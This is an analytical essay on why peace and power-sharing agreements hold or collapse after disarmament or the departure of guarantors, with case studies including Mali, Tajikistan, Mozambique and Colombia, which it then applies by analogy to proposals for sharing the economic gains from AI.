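
Researchers on the same project have argued for standing dialogue mechanisms, such as joint committees that keep meeting after a deal. Such a committee gives each side somewhere to take a complaint before it retaliates, and costs far less than a large mission. This fits an earlier finding by some of the same researchers that sharing power in commissions was associated with a lower risk of renewed conflict.

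One of the 14 peace processes in the study was in Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea. Its 2001 peace agreement created a joint body in which the national and regional governments could settle disputes. Unarmed monitors from neighbouring countries left in 2003, and the last UN mission left in 2005. In a non-binding referendum in 2019, almost 98 per cent of voters chose independence. The two governments have since argued about the result but have not gone back to war. However, Papua New Guinea's army is small, so the government has less to gain from breaking the agreement than it would with a stronger army.

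The project describes all 14 processes, including those in Myanmar and Mali, as having eventually ended violence through a settlement after earlier relapses. Both countries were at war in 2024, so a settlement can appear successful for several years and then fail.

### Guarantors who leave or will not fight

A UN mission of about 2,500 peacekeepers supported Rwanda's 1993 power-sharing agreement. When the genocide began in April 1994, Rwandan soldiers killed ten of the mission's Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its troops. Two weeks after the killings, the Security Council voted to cut the mission to 270 people. The extremists who organised the genocide had correctly guessed that outside governments would not accept many casualties. Under Walter's rules, 2,500 troops would count as a visible commitment, but their presence did not show that any government would send reinforcements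 if they were attacked.

A peacekeeping mission can also stay and fail to protect any party to a bargain. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a UN brigade with orders to attack armed groups helped defeat the M23 rebels in 2013. M23 later returned with support from Rwanda's army. It captured the city of Goma in January 2025, although UN troops were still there, and took Bukavu the following month, after the UN had withdrawn from Bukavu's province. UN troops made little difference to which city fell because they were not strong enough to stop an advance backed by a neighbouring state.

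### Mali

Mali went back to war despite a peace agreement, a monitoring committee and one of the UN's largest missions. Tuareg separatists rebelled in the north in 2012, and jihadist groups soon pushed them out of the main towns. French troops drove the jihadists back in 2013, and the UN mission, MINUSMA, arrived that July.

Mali's government signed the Algiers accord with a coalition of northern separatists and a group of pro-government militias in May and June 2015. The accord offered the north elected regional assemblies with wider powers, more representation in national institutions and places in the army for former rebels. In return, the separatists accepted Mali's unity. Algeria led the mediation and chaired the committee that monitored the accord. The jihadists were not part of the accord and went on fighting.

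The signatories had completed only 22 per cent of the accord's provisions by 2017 and 23 per cent by 2020, according to its independent observer, the Carter Center. Joint patrols of soldiers and former rebels were supposed to build trust, but in January 2017 a jihadist suicide bomber attacked the camp in Gao where the patrols were gathering and killed dozens of fighters. Many separatists kept their weapons, and the army had little presence in Kidal, their main town. MINUSMA had about 13,000 soldiers and police, but it had to protect itself as well as the accord. More than 300 of its members died in ten years.

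The balance of power then shifted. Army officers seized power in coups in 2020 and 2021, brought in Russian mercenaries from the Wagner Group and bought Turkish drones. French troops left in August 2022. That December the separatists stopped attending the monitoring committee, complaining that the government had lost interest in the accord. In June 2023 Mali's foreign minister asked the Security Council to withdraw MINUSMA without delay. The Council ended the mission's mandate within two weeks and gave it until 31 December to leave.

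Fighting between the signatories resumed before the UN mission had left. The army wanted to occupy each base as the UN left it, but the separatists said this would break their ceasefire. The two sides clashed at Ber in August, and the separatists attacked army camps across the north in September. UN troops left Kidal on 31 October, earlier than planned, and separatists moved into the base. Two weeks later, the army and Wagner captured the town. The government declared the accord over on 25 January 2024, accusing Algeria of hostile acts.

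The war continued after the government's victory in Kidal. In July 2024 separatists and jihadists inflicted heavy losses on a convoy of soldiers and Wagner fighters near Tinzaouaten, on the Algerian border. Several separatist groups merged that November to form the Azawad Liberation Front. In spring 2025 Algeria, the accord's chief mediator, shot down a Malian drone near the border, and the two countries recalled their ambassadors. From September, the jihadist coalition JNIM blocked fuel deliveries to the capital, Bamako, and in late October the shortage led the government to close schools nationwide for two weeks.

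MINUSMA's departure made the fighting start sooner because it forced the two sides to compete for the bases. It is less likely to have caused the collapse on its own, since the accord had stalled years earlier and the government had already found allies who would help it take the north by force. MINUSMA was also a weak guarantor because it needed the government's consent to stay. The government had the most to gain from breaking the bargain, and it could make the mission leave before doing so.

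### Syria in Lebanon, 1990 to 2005

Lebanon's government could not get rid of its guarantor, Syria, so easily. Under the 1989 Taif Agreement, Syrian troops were to help the government restore its authority for up to two years and then pull back to the east of the country. In October 1990 they defeated General Michel Aoun, who had rejected the agreement, and most militias gave up their heavy weapons the next year. Syria met all of Walter's conditions. It had a strong interest in Lebanon and tens of thousands of troops there, and it had shown that it would use them.

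Syria did not pull back on time, and it used its position to help its allies. It let Hezbollah keep its weapons to fight Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon. When the government banned the Lebanese Forces party in 1994, its leaders who had resisted Syrian influence had no guarantor to turn to. Syria also had Lebanon's constitution amended twice so that friendly presidents could each stay three extra years. Civil war did not return in these 15 years, but the weaker Christian parties had little reason to think the bargain was safe.

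Syria withdrew in April 2005, after the murder of former prime minister Rafik Hariri led to mass protests and foreign pressure. The Taif Agreement survived, but its terms soon changed. In May 2008 the government tried to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network, and Hezbollah seized much of west Beirut in fighting that killed dozens of people. Qatar then mediated a deal that gave Hezbollah and its allies 11 of the 30 cabinet seats, enough to block major decisions.

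After Syria withdrew, Hezbollah used force to get a larger share of power, and the other parties accepted the change instead of fighting a long war they would probably have lost. The idea of misalignment would lead us to expect this outcome.

### UN cuts and what happens after peacekeepers leave

The UN is withdrawing peacekeepers because it is short of money. In October 2025, officials said it would cut about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions, or 13,000 to 14,000 people. The main reason was uncertainty over payments from the United States, which is responsible for about a quarter of the peacekeeping budget and already owed more than $2 billion. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave the UN's Peacebuilding Commission and Peacebuilding Fund, which support countries after wars.

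Some missions are closing altogether. In August 2025 the Security Council voted to end its force in southern Lebanon on 31 December 2026 and gave it a year from then to leave. The UN's political mission in Somalia, which had no peacekeeping troops, closed at the end of October 2026.

Bargains can survive the departure of their guarantors. Haile Selassie lost power in 1974, but Sudan's peace lasted until 1983. American troops left Lebanon in 1958, within months of arriving, and the next civil war began in 1975. UN peacekeepers left Sierra Leone in 2005, Côte d'Ivoire in 2017 and Liberia in 2018, and none of the three had returned to civil war by the end of 2025. Nicholas Sambanis found in a 2008 article that the benefits of UN missions continue in the long run but fade.

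The successful withdrawals are a poor guide to the present cuts. The UN left Sierra Leone and Liberia gradually, after elections and years without serious fighting, so the peace there was probably already fairly secure. The present cuts are a response to a lack of money rather than to better security, and they include missions in South Sudan, Congo and the Central African Republic, where armed groups are still strong. The cuts cannot have caused the escalation in South Sudan in early 2025, because the UN announced them months later. But they leave fewer people to monitor ceasefires and protect civilians where a bargain has broken down or could soon break down.

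## What happens to a bargain once one side can no longer fight

Once peacekeepers leave, a bargain depends on what each side can still do to the other. Former rebels who have handed over their weapons can do much less than when they signed. Economists have analysed a similar problem in dictatorships, where the ruler's allies also keep their posts only while he has a reason to let them.

### When rulers can expel a partner

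In 2008 Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a simple model of this problem. Each ruler has a certain strength, and any group with more than half the combined strength of the current rulers can expel the rest for good. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop there, so the survivors may expel each other by the same rule.

Suppose three factions have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them together have more than half of the total of 12 and could expel the third. But the stronger of the remaining two would then have more than half of their combined strength and could expel the weaker one. The weaker member of any pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay. If the strongest faction grows from 5 to 8, it has more than half of the new total of 15 and rules alone.

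Disarmament can have the same effect. If the faction with a strength of 3 gives up all its weapons, the total falls to 9, and the faction with 5 can expel both of the others. The faction with 4 loses its place even though its strength has not changed. The strongest faction can also be expelled. If a fourth faction with a strength of 10 joins the original three, they can expel it because they hold 12 of the total of 22, and they can then safely stay together.

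The model considers only force, and it assumes that expelling a partner requires no money and carries no risk. If removing a weak partner costs money or carries a small risk of revolt, a ruler may prefer to let him keep a modest share. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite research suggesting that many dictatorships are balances between factions that cannot defeat each other. They also cite Milan Svolik's data, in which coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002. A partner inside the government may therefore be dangerous without his own army if officers would follow him, but disarmed rebels who command no soldiers cannot make this threat.

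### Why a passing threat can lead to lasting institutions

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why rich rulers facing a revolution sometimes gave poor people the vote, when they could have kept power and promised more public spending. They argue that poor people would not have believed that promise, because the rulers would have had no reason to keep spending once the threat of revolution had passed.

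Suppose that the rulers can transfer at most 1 a year to the poor, that an income of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and that a revolution would be worth 4 to the poor. If the poor can organise a revolt in only one year in ten, the rulers will pay only in those years. A payment now and the expected later ones are together worth 1.9, which is less than a revolution, so the poor revolt. If the poor get the vote and can set the transfer every year, the transfers are worth 10, and they accept. But if they could threaten a revolt in one year in two, the rulers' promises would be worth 5.5, and the poor would accept them without the vote. A group that will soon lose its strength therefore has the most reason to demand a say in future decisions instead of a promise about them.

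Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is partial evidence for this. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that supporters of reform did better in the 1831 election in places close to the farm labourers' riots of 1830. The riots ended, but Parliament never reversed the reform. However, it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers, the group whose riots had posed the threat, had to wait until 1884.

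An institution protects a weak group only if the strong cannot easily abolish or rig it. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by James Fearon in which only the threat of protest makes rulers hold regular elections. Elections still depend on that threat, but they may make it easier to use, because everyone learns at the same time when a ruler cancels or steals one. A quota of ministries, which many peace agreements offer, gives less protection, because the president still chooses and dismisses the ministers, and few people outside a minister's party notice when one leaves.

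### Tajikistan: the peace lasted and the share did not

Tajikistan's civil war began in 1992, less than a year after independence, and killed more than 50,000 people. The government of Emomali Rahmon, which had Russian support, fought the United Tajik Opposition (UTO), an alliance of Islamists and secular democrats. The UTO's main party was the Islamic Renaissance Party.

The UTO began to lose its ability to fight before it signed the peace agreement. Its bases were in northern Afghanistan, where the commander Ahmad Shah Massoud needed Russian help against the Taliban. In 1996 he told the UTO to leave or lose its supplies. Mullojanov (2023), in *Tajikistan's Peace Process*, calls the loss of this refuge a turning point. The UTO had asked for half of all government posts, but in June 1997 it accepted 30 per cent.

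| Date | The opposition's armed strength | Its share of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | It loses its Afghan bases and supply routes | The government promises it 30 per cent of posts |
| 1999–2000 | It announces that it has disbanded its forces, though many fighters serve in the army in their own units | The quota lapses after elections, and the Islamic Renaissance Party wins two seats in parliament |
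| 2001–05 | The government breaks up these units and dismisses most of the men | It loses almost all its remaining influence |
| 2006–09 | The government dismisses or arrests nearly all its main commanders | The party keeps its two seats |
| 2015 | A revolt by a former opposition general fails in September | The party loses both seats in March, and the Supreme Court bans it in September |

Nobody knows how large the UTO's share was at its peak. *Tajikistan Case Study* (Heathershaw and Mullojonov, 2018) states in its summary that the government never delivered the 30 per cent, but in its main text that this was partly achieved at the national level. The UTO's military commander, Mirzo Ziyoev, became minister for emergencies and kept his own troops. Disarmament was incomplete. By the end of 1998, 6,238 fighters had registered but had handed in only 2,119 weapons.

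The government used the opposition's fighters before it got rid of them. Former UTO commanders helped defeat Mahmud Khudoiberdiev, a warlord who had changed sides five times during the war (Driscoll 2009). When Khudoiberdiev's men seized the centre of the country's second city in November 1998, Ziyoev's troops helped drive them out. In terms of the coalition model, the UTO had helped remove a third armed faction, which left it alone with the stronger government. The government dismissed Ziyoev in 2006, and he died in unclear circumstances during a military operation in 2009.

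Rahmon also turned on his own side. The former head of his presidential guard went to prison in 2004. According to Heathershaw and Mullojonov, Driscoll found that militias that had fought for the government were no more likely to survive than those that had fought against it. This suggests Rahmon was removing anyone who could use force against him, not just punishing old enemies.

The UTO's share disappeared for other reasons besides the loss of weapons. The agreement itself ended the quota after the first elections, which Mullojanov's opposition interviewees called a major mistake. UTO leaders also lost public support because they agreed to limit their criticism of the government and many people believed they were selling posts. The UTO had lost most of its fighting power by 2005, but Rahmon did not ban the party until 2015. Disarmament made the ban easy but does not explain its timing.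 Mullojanov thinks a sudden purge might have restarted the war, which would explain why Rahmon moved slowly at first.

Tajikistan has not returned to civil war, though local fighting has broken out several times, and security forces killed dozens of people in the eastern region of Gorno-Badakhshan in 2022. Millions of Tajiks have gone to work in Russia, and Heathershaw and Mullojonov think this helped keep the peace by giving men of fighting age somewhere else to go. But the leaders of the Islamic Renaissance Party are in prison or in exile, so for them the bargain failed completely.

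### Mozambique: a small armed force and a larger share

In Mozambique, the former rebels kept some of their weapons and gained a larger share of power after using them. The 1992 agreement between the ruling party, Frelimo, and the rebel movement Renamo provided for a new army with 15,000 soldiers from each side. Only about 12,000 joined, about 3,700 of them from Renamo. Most of the other fighters went home, but Renamo kept a few hundred armed men, whom it described as a guard for its leader, Afonso Dhlakama.

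Renamo won 112 of the 250 seats in parliament in 1994. Over the next 15 years the government retired many of Renamo's officers from the army, and by 2009 the party had only 51 seats. In October 2012 Dhlakama moved back to a camp in the Gorongosa mountains with armed followers, and fighting began the following April. His men could not have taken the capital, but they could attack traffic on the main north-south road and threaten the railway that carried coal to the coast.

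In February 2014 parliament met one of Renamo's main demands by giving it more places on the bodies that run elections. A ceasefire came a few weeks before the October election, in which Renamo won 89 seats. Fighting resumed in 2015 and stopped again with a truce in December 2016. The president had appointed provincial governors until parliament changed the constitution in 2018 so that each governor would come from the party that won the province's election.

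These concessions are fairly good evidence that even a small armed force can protect a share, because the government had resisted the same demands for years when Renamo made them peacefully. But the peace broke down in the process.

Dhlakama died in May 2018. His successor, Ossufo Momade, signed a new agreement in August 2019 that covered 5,221 fighters, and Renamo closed its last base in June 2023. Disarmament alone does not explain Renamo's losses, because Frelimo won all ten governorships in October 2019, when most of these fighters were still armed. Observers reported serious irregularities in the voting. The government also transferred many of the governors' powers to a new official in each province, appointed by the president.

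Renamo fell to 28 seats in 2024, partly because Venâncio Mondlane, a popular politician, had left to run for president with the support of a smaller party, Podemos, which won 43 seats. Renamo probably would have lost ground to him even if it had kept its weapons. Dhlakama's death may have weakened the party more than disarmament did, since he had been able to call fighters back to the bush.

### Colombia: guaranteed seats and murdered fighters

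Colombia's FARC rebels signed a peace agreement in November 2016 and had handed in their personal weapons by June 2017. About 13,000 people registered as former members. The agreement guaranteed the FARC's party ten seats in Congress for two terms. This guarantee held even though the party won less than 1 per cent of the vote in both 2018 and 2022. The guarantee ended in July 2026, so the party must now win any seats through elections.

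Progress on the rest of the agreement has been slower. The Kroc Institute, which tracks the agreement's 578 commitments, found that the parties had completed about 23 per cent by the end of 2018 but only about 32 per cent by late 2023. The early commitments included the ceasefire and disarmament, which the government wanted at least as much as the FARC did. Many of the later ones concerned land reform and rural development, and the FARC no longer had an army to back its demands for them. But these reforms were also expensive and difficult, and Iván Duque, president from 2018 to 2022, had campaigned against parts of the agreement. The slowdown fits the idea that governments stop sharing when the threat has gone, but some slowdown would probably have happened anyway.

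By the middle of 2025, more than 450 former FARC members had been murdered, about 3.5 per cent of those who registered. That is about 400 murders a year per 100,000 people, around 16 times Colombia's overall rate. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having been in the FARC, because many former members are men living in violent areas. Other armed groups, including FARC factions that rejected the agreement or returned to war, committed most of the killings. The government's inability to protect former fighters was therefore a greater danger to most of them than the risk that it would break its word.

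Such failures can affect groups that are still armed. Kaplan (2024), in *Reintegration Around the World*, describes an earlier case in Colombia, where more than 3,500 people demobilised under a 1953 amnesty. The government broke promises to them, and in 1955 it attacked communist groups that had kept their weapons. Guerrillas elsewhere concluded that they were better off staying armed. A government that still faces other rebels therefore has a reason to treat the disarmed ones well.

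Keeping weapons is not always safer, though. In 1985 the FARC helped found a party, the Patriotic Union, while its own fighters stayed armed. Colombia's special peace court has counted 5,733 people connected with the party who were murdered or disappeared. The FARC's army could not protect the party's unarmed politicians in the towns, and its existence gave their enemies an excuse to treat them as guerrillas.

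### What can take the place of weapons

A disarmed group may have other ways to protect its share. Researchers have not compared these protections directly, so the evidence comes mostly from individual countries.

Votes are the most common substitute for the ability to fight. *Mediating the political transformation of non-state armed groups* reports that more than a third of the armed groups that signed peace agreements between 1975 and 2018 later took part in party politics. For votes to work as a substitute, a group needs enough supporters and an honest count. The FARC's party lacked the supporters. The Islamic Renaissance Party never won more than two of 63 seats, although Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan bans Islamic Revival Party* (2015) describes it as the country's second-largest party. El Salvador's former rebels, the FMLN, had both enough supporters and an honest count. They disarmed in 1992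 and won the presidency in 2009, so a group's share of power can grow after it gives up its weapons. The Salvadoran agreement had also removed many army officers and created a new police force, which made it harder for the other side to use force against the FMLN.

Courts can help if the ruler does not control them. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the next three governments had to carry out the peace agreement in good faith. In 2019 it upheld a vote in Congress against Duque's attempt to change the law governing the special peace court. In 2022 it found that the state was failing to protect former fighters, but they continued to be murdered. A court can stop a president from changing a law more easily than it can make police officers guard a remote village. In Tajikistan, the government used the courts against the opposition. *Attack on the Opposition in Tajikistan* reports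 a conviction rate of nearly 100 per cent in the court that would have tried the general who revolted in 2015, which helps explain why he chose to fight.

A group without an army can still put pressure on a ruler through strikes and protests. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood argues that in South Africa, strikes and unrest reduced the profits of white-owned businesses until their owners preferred a democratic settlement. The African National Congress had a fairly weak armed wing, so the case is good evidence that economic disruption can win a group a share of power. Disruption works less well for groups whose members the economy can do without. In Mozambique, protests over the 2024 election closed roads, ports and the main border crossing for weeks, and more than 300 people died. The ruling party, Frelimo, kept the presidency, but in March 2025 it agreed with several opposition parties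 to discuss changes to the constitution and the electoral law.

Protest has also become less effective. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53 per cent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though violent ones had done worse. These figures cover attempts to overthrow governments or win independence. Defending a few ministries is easier than that, but people may be less willing to protest for a former rebel's cabinet post.

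Foreign backers can protect a disarmed group for as long as doing so serves their interests. Palik found that 78 of 292 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2021 provided for all three parts of a full disarmament programme, in which fighters hand in their weapons, leave their units and return to civilian life. Outsiders had a role in 62 per cent of these provisions, so in about 30 agreements fighters were to complete the whole process without outside involvement. Palik compared the texts of the agreements and did not test whether outside involvement helped the disarmed side keep its share.

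Outside powers did little to help the UTO. Russia pressed it to sign and kept supporting the government. Russia mainly wanted a stable government on the Afghan border, so it had little reason to protect the opposition. Mullojanov reports that UN and European monitors allegedly disregarded many complaints from former UTO officials about arrests and broken promises between 2000 and 2004. The UN voiced concern about the 2015 ban on the Islamic Renaissance Party, and Russia's Supreme Court later banned the party too, according to RFE/RL's *Russia's Supreme Court Bans Islamic Renaissance Party Of Tajikistan*.

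A group that can rearm is still something of a threat. Kaplan's data cover 149 disarmament programmes in 54 countries since 1953. In at least 23 of these programmes, armed groups recruited significant numbers of former fighters again. The true number may be higher, because only 49 programmes had a formal evaluation. But rearming seems to help a group only if it stays united. Renamo went back to war under its own leader and won concessions. In Colombia, the FARC's former chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, took up arms again in 2019 with a small faction, which did nothing for the party he had left. Sally Sharif's new dataset, described in *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration?* (2026), could help to test these ideas. It records how far 83 programmes had progressed each year and whether governments were keeping their other promises, so researchers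 could see whether governments slow down on those promises once the weapons are gone.

A ruler may also keep sharing with people whose skills or taxes he needs. White Zimbabweans lost control of the army in 1980, but the constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for them and protected their farms from forced sale for ten years. The government abolished the seats in 1987, as soon as the constitution made this easier. The farmers, who grew much of what the country exported, kept most of their land for another 13 years. In 2000 many of them supported a new opposition party that threatened Robert Mugabe's hold on power. His government then backed the occupation of their farms and took most of the farms, although this ruined the country's main export industry.

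Egorov and Sonin's discussion of loyalty and competence helps explain this. Capable subordinates make a government work better, but they are also more likely to succeed if they turn against the ruler, so dictators often prefer loyal people who are less able. A group's usefulness can protect it for a long time, but that protection is weakest when the group seems to threaten the ruler's survival.

White South Africans have kept much more than white Zimbabweans did. Their main party gave up its guaranteed cabinet places in 1996, two years after it lost power, but white owners still hold most of the country's private farmland. The government needs their taxes and investment and also faces independent courts and competitive elections, so it is hard to say which of these has protected them most. They also lost less armed strength at first than one might expect from the change of government. Kaplan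 reports that the old army dominated the merger of the former enemies' forces.

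## What the evidence suggests about promises to share the gains from AI

A group that has given up its weapons may keep its share because the government still needs its work or taxes. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take this protection away from most people. If companies can replace workers with software and robots, and governments can do without taxpayers, officials and soldiers, they might stop paying the public the share of the gains they had agreed to.

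No study of civil war has tested promises to share the gains from AI. The main writers on AI compare it with oil rather than with peace agreements, so applying the evidence from peace bargains to AI is an argument by analogy. The change these writers fear also mostly hasn't happened yet. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports no evidence of widespread job disruption from AI as of July 2026.

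### Why dependence on people may protect them

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A state that taxes its workers has a reason to build schools. If AI does the work, the state can tax AI companies instead, and spending on schools brings in no extra revenue.

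They base this on the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have slow growth and widespread poverty. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. Neither would be true of a state that lived off advanced AI. They think the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway, which gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 per cent. In the average rich country, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022.

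Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Companies may have good reasons to replace their staff, and ministries may have good reasons to automate their work, but together these decisions would leave governments and markets with less need to respond to people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned about a deliberate seizure of power. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), they point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A president, general or head of an AI company might not need them if he controlled AI systems better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

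All three arguments describe a shift in relative power, which makes promises hard to keep in Robert Powell's model of war. By analogy, the public would be losing power, while the owners of AI and the governments that tax them would be gaining it. The public would then have a reason to bargain now, while those groups still need its cooperation, and to distrust any promise of later payment.

### Replies from oil states and pensioners

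Norway did not suffer from the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept this, and cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that fairly democratic ones did not. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway, which had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. But the United States and many other rich countries also had courts and elections long before AI, so in this respect they are closer to Norway than to most oil states. Political scientists also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic.

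Oman is a harder case for Drago and Laine because it was never a democracy. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers feared revolt.

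Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who buys off his people can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones may make revolt hopeless. Oman's history counts against the first point, because public services kept expanding for decades after the government had defeated a left-wing rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar by 1976. But the sultan may have feared another revolt, and protests in 2011 won more public jobs, so Oman doesn't show what a ruler would do if revolt were impossible.

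Rich democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which probably protects their pensions more than their past work does. But pensioners are a minority, and the workers who support them expect to become pensioners themselves, neither of which would be true if most people lived on transfers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside a gradual loss of human influence. The assumption about influence seems weaker, because voters who start to lose their jobs have a reason to organise while governments still need them.

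### Three proposals

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar commitment. From 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limit was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the limit in a restructuring completed in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares instead.

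Suppose the old limits would have allowed investors $1 trillion in total. If the company had $1.2 trillion to distribute, the non-profit would get $200 billion under the old terms and about $310 billion under the new ones. If the company had $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $9 trillion under the old terms and only $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The new terms are therefore worse in the very situation a windfall promise is meant for. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the change, but the public had no vote on it.

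Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a compulsory scheme, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. Companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI would have to issue new shares until a public fund owned half of each company. A seven-member commission would vote with these shares and choose directors. Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The money could also go towards housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill seems unlikely to pass, although 69 per cent of respondents supported giving a public fund half of these companies' stock in a survey described in Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026).

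OpenAI suggested a milder version in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). AI companies would provide some of the money for the proposed fund, which would also invest in other kinds of business. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the ideas a starting point.

The third proposal is a government stake in a company, negotiated between the two. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about such a deal. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is a one-time sum of about $175 for each American. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance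 against regulation.

The answers in this table are inferences from the terms of each proposal:

| | Windfall promise | Sanders's fund | Negotiated stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change or cancel it? | The company, sometimes with regulators' consent | Congress, or the courts | The administration, within the terms of the deal |
| What leverage does the public keep? | Public criticism | Votes in elections, and the fund's votes in the companies | Votes in elections |
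| When does the transfer happen? | After the gains arrive | Shares at once, payments every year | Shares at once, with no promised payments |
| Who enforces it? | Courts, if the promise is a contract | The tax authorities, then Congress | The administration |
| Does it depend on one source of revenue? | Yes, one company's profits | Yes, AI companies | Yes, one or a few AI companies |
| Could someone seize the asset? | The company holds it until it pays | Congress could redirect it | The administration could sell it |

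### Getting the money to the public

Under both the fund and the negotiated stake, the company promises to hand over shares to the state, and the state promises to pass the benefits on to the public. By analogy with the upfront payment in Powell's model, shares that a company hands over now are safer than profits it promises for later. But Drago and Laine's argument casts doubt on the state's promise.

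Sanders's bill leaves this second promise fairly weak. It authorises annual payments of 5 per cent of the fund's value, but Congress would still have to vote for the money. Alaska's experience suggests that such payments could be cut. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on annual spending decisions. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Still, Alaska has kept paying the dividend, probably because most recipients can vote.

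The payments would also depend on one industry. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise it. But large American companies typically pay dividends of only 1 to 2 per cent of their value each year, so the fund would have to sell shares or make the companies pay out far more than usual. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the public's payments would fall too. A fund like OpenAI's, with a wider range of investments, would reduce this risk. That seems an advantage by analogy with South Sudan, where the government could not pay its partners after it lost its oil income.

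The bill lets the president dismiss the commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, to protect them from political pressure. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The ruling probably means a president could also dismiss Sanders's commissioners at will, though no court has considered the bill.

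A negotiated stake has even fewer safeguards. A special inspector general and a congressional panel oversaw the stakes that the U.S. government took during the 2008 financial crisis, but its current stakes have no such oversight, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). By analogy with a civil war settlement, the state would be a guarantor with a financial interest in one side.

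Shares given directly to individuals would be harder to take back. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes a proposal to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A government that wanted these shares back would have to take private property from millions of families. But the owners might sell too early. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who became very rich. No form of ownership is safe from a government that ignores the courts. During the war in Tigray, Ethiopia's federal government froze the companies that the EFFORT fund had owned for decades.

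### How AI differs from a civil war

Most people who would receive a share of AI's gains live under governments they did not recently fight. Many have working courts and elections, which most countries lack just after a civil war. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to their Social Security pensions, so Congress can reduce them at any time. It has seldom done so, because voters would object. This is good evidence that a democracy can keep a promise for decades without a binding contract. It is weaker evidence about a future in which most voters pay little tax, and it would not apply if someone used AI to seize power.

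Courts also protect the companies. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The property rights that would protect individual shares could therefore also stop the public from getting a large share.

The public is also not an armed faction, so the analogy with civil wars may exaggerate the danger. Rulers in Tajikistan and Sudan removed partners partly because they feared a coup. Pensioners and unemployed office workers can't stage a coup, so a government has less reason to exclude them. They would also probably lose their leverage more slowly than a faction that has to disarm within a few months of signing a deal, and could use strikes and votes in the meantime to seek better terms. But unarmed people can also be easy to rob. South Sudan's government survived the loss of its oil money partly by letting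 its supporters plunder civilians. The public also has no single leader who can negotiate for it, and some of its members own shares in AI companies.

Several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, whereas many peace bargains depend on one ruler. In the coalition model, a weak member can be safe if its partners would turn on each other once it was gone. By analogy, competing AI companies may each need public support against the others, and a government can threaten to favour a company's rival. The public would lose this protection if one company got far ahead.

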